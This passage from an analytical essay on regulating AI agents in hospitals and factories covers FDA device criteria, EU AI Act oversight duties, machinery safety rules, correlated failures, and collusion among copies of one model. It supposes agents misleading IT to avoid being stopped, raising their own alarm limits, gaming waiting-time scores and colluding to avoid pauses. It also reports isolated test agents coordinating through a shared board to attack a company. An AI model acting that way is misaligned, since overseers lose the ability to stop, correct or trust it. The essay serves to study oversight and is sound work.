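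The guidance is stricter about short time periods, whereas the horizon condition concerns long ones. Software that estimates the risk of complications in the year after a lung transplant can escape enforcement, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. By that standard, the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device, since it recommends intensive-care treatment every four hours. A long prediction period isn't worrying in itself, because a program that only estimates risk doesn't choose actions by their consequences.

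Scheduling software is largely outside this system because the Cures Act separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including appointment schedules. A program that assigns beds by availability would probably be excluded, though one that judged which patients were well enough to go home might not be. As a result, the FDA may not oversee a bed agent that meets all five conditions, even though it oversees an image classifier that meets none of them. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, but it leaves hospitals to control the agent's permissions themselves.

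The FDA has begun to consider AI agents. On August 18, 2026, it published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to Covington, the paper rates risk both by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. The FDA also asks whether multi-step action, the use of external tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

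The first scale is close to the condition on reach. The second fits instrumental subgoals less well, because an agent can cause harm with an output that is correct by its own objective. For example, when the bed agent held a surgical bed for medical patients, it correctly identified the choice that would shorten the waits it was scored on.

Firm rules are probably years away. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, supported the two scales in its comments but warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years after a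 2021 action plan. It also notes that the new paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

### European rules for AI and machinery

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need outside checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The listed uses include emergency patient triage, assigning work to employees based on their behavior or personal traits, and safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. A program that only matches jobs to machines would not normally be on the list.

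The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to override the system's output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements restrict a system's reach, but a stop button works only if somebody decides to press it. An agent that sent IT exaggerated reports could meet the design requirement and still make a stop less likely. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This duty is relevant to the retraining loops that can reward a prediction for coming true.

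For factory robots, the Machinery Regulation is more specific. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. A control system that can change its own behavior and works with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function if the change could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. That last rule would prohibit the most dangerous version of the controller that raised its own alarm limit. The regulation would do less to stop a delivery robot from blocking an aisle with carts if the aisle was inside its permitted space.

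| Rule | Applies from | How it restricts reach | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria for decision support | Already in use | A clinician makes the decision | Administrative software |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | People can override and stop the system | Attempts to influence those people |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | Limits on task, movement and safety settings | Harmful actions within those limits |

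None of the three directly limits how far ahead a system plans or what counts toward its score, although risk management under the AI Act could lead a developer to change either. A hospital or factory can set such limits in its contract with the supplier, for example by requiring that each job end with the shift and that the supplier score each job separately.

### One supplier's model at many sites

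If many hospitals or factories buy from the same supplier, they share its mistakes. Suppose two neighboring hospitals take each other's patients in an emergency. Both update their bed software on the same night, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking it. Both programs would fail 0.01% of the time if the suppliers were independent, but up to 1% of the time, or up to 100 times as often, if the hospitals installed the same update from the same supplier. This can happen without the software pursuing any goal, and a simple remedy is for the hospitals to update on different nights.

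Subtle errors are harder to find. If every hospital uses the same model and it underestimates the needs of one group of patients, comparing hospitals won't reveal the error, because they all show the same pattern.

Agents can also cause a joint problem by making the same sensible decision. Suppose 20 factories use the same purchasing agent, which reads that steel may run short and orders 10% more than usual for each factory. If the steelmaker can supply only 5% more, the orders create the shortage. Each agent builds a reserve for its own factory, which is an instrumental subgoal, without coordinating with the others. Gwern describes a similar effect in navigation apps, which can make traffic worse by sending each driver along the route that looks best for them.

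To pursue power together, the agents would also have to model one another, benefit from acting together, and be able to communicate or predict what the others will do. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few participants, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. Collusion is harder when there are many participants, their objectives conflict, and a single defector can expose the plan.

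Copies of one model in 200 hospitals are very similar, which makes collusion easier, but their number and possibly conflicting objectives make it harder. If each hospital scores its agent on that hospital's waiting times, each agent does better when ambulances go to other hospitals. Scoring all the agents on regional waiting times would remove that conflict and probably help patients, but it would also give the agents a common interest in avoiding a pause that affected the whole region.

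An incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests shows that separate agents can coordinate when they find a way to communicate. Tsipursky reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that together the agents reached milestones they probably could not have reached alone. Because the incident involved cybersecurity tests, it is weak evidence that schedulers would seek power together. It is much better evidence for Tsipursky's conclusion that limits on each agent may not limit a group that shares tools, credentials or information.

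When agents behave alike, an engineer can often find out whether they are coordinating by blocking communication between them. For example, if the agents at 200 hospitals all ask IT to postpone the same update, and still do so when they can't exchange messages, they are probably making the same request because they run the same model and have the same incentive. If the requests stop, the agents were probably relying on one another.

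The test is not conclusive, because identical copies might predict one another well enough to act together without exchanging messages. Drexler considers a worst case of this kind, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and collude with them. He replies that they would also infer that different systems with opposing roles exist, which would make collusion too risky. This argument is weaker if a hospital group uses copies of one model both to run its wards and to check the results, so the group has good reason to buy the checker from another developer.
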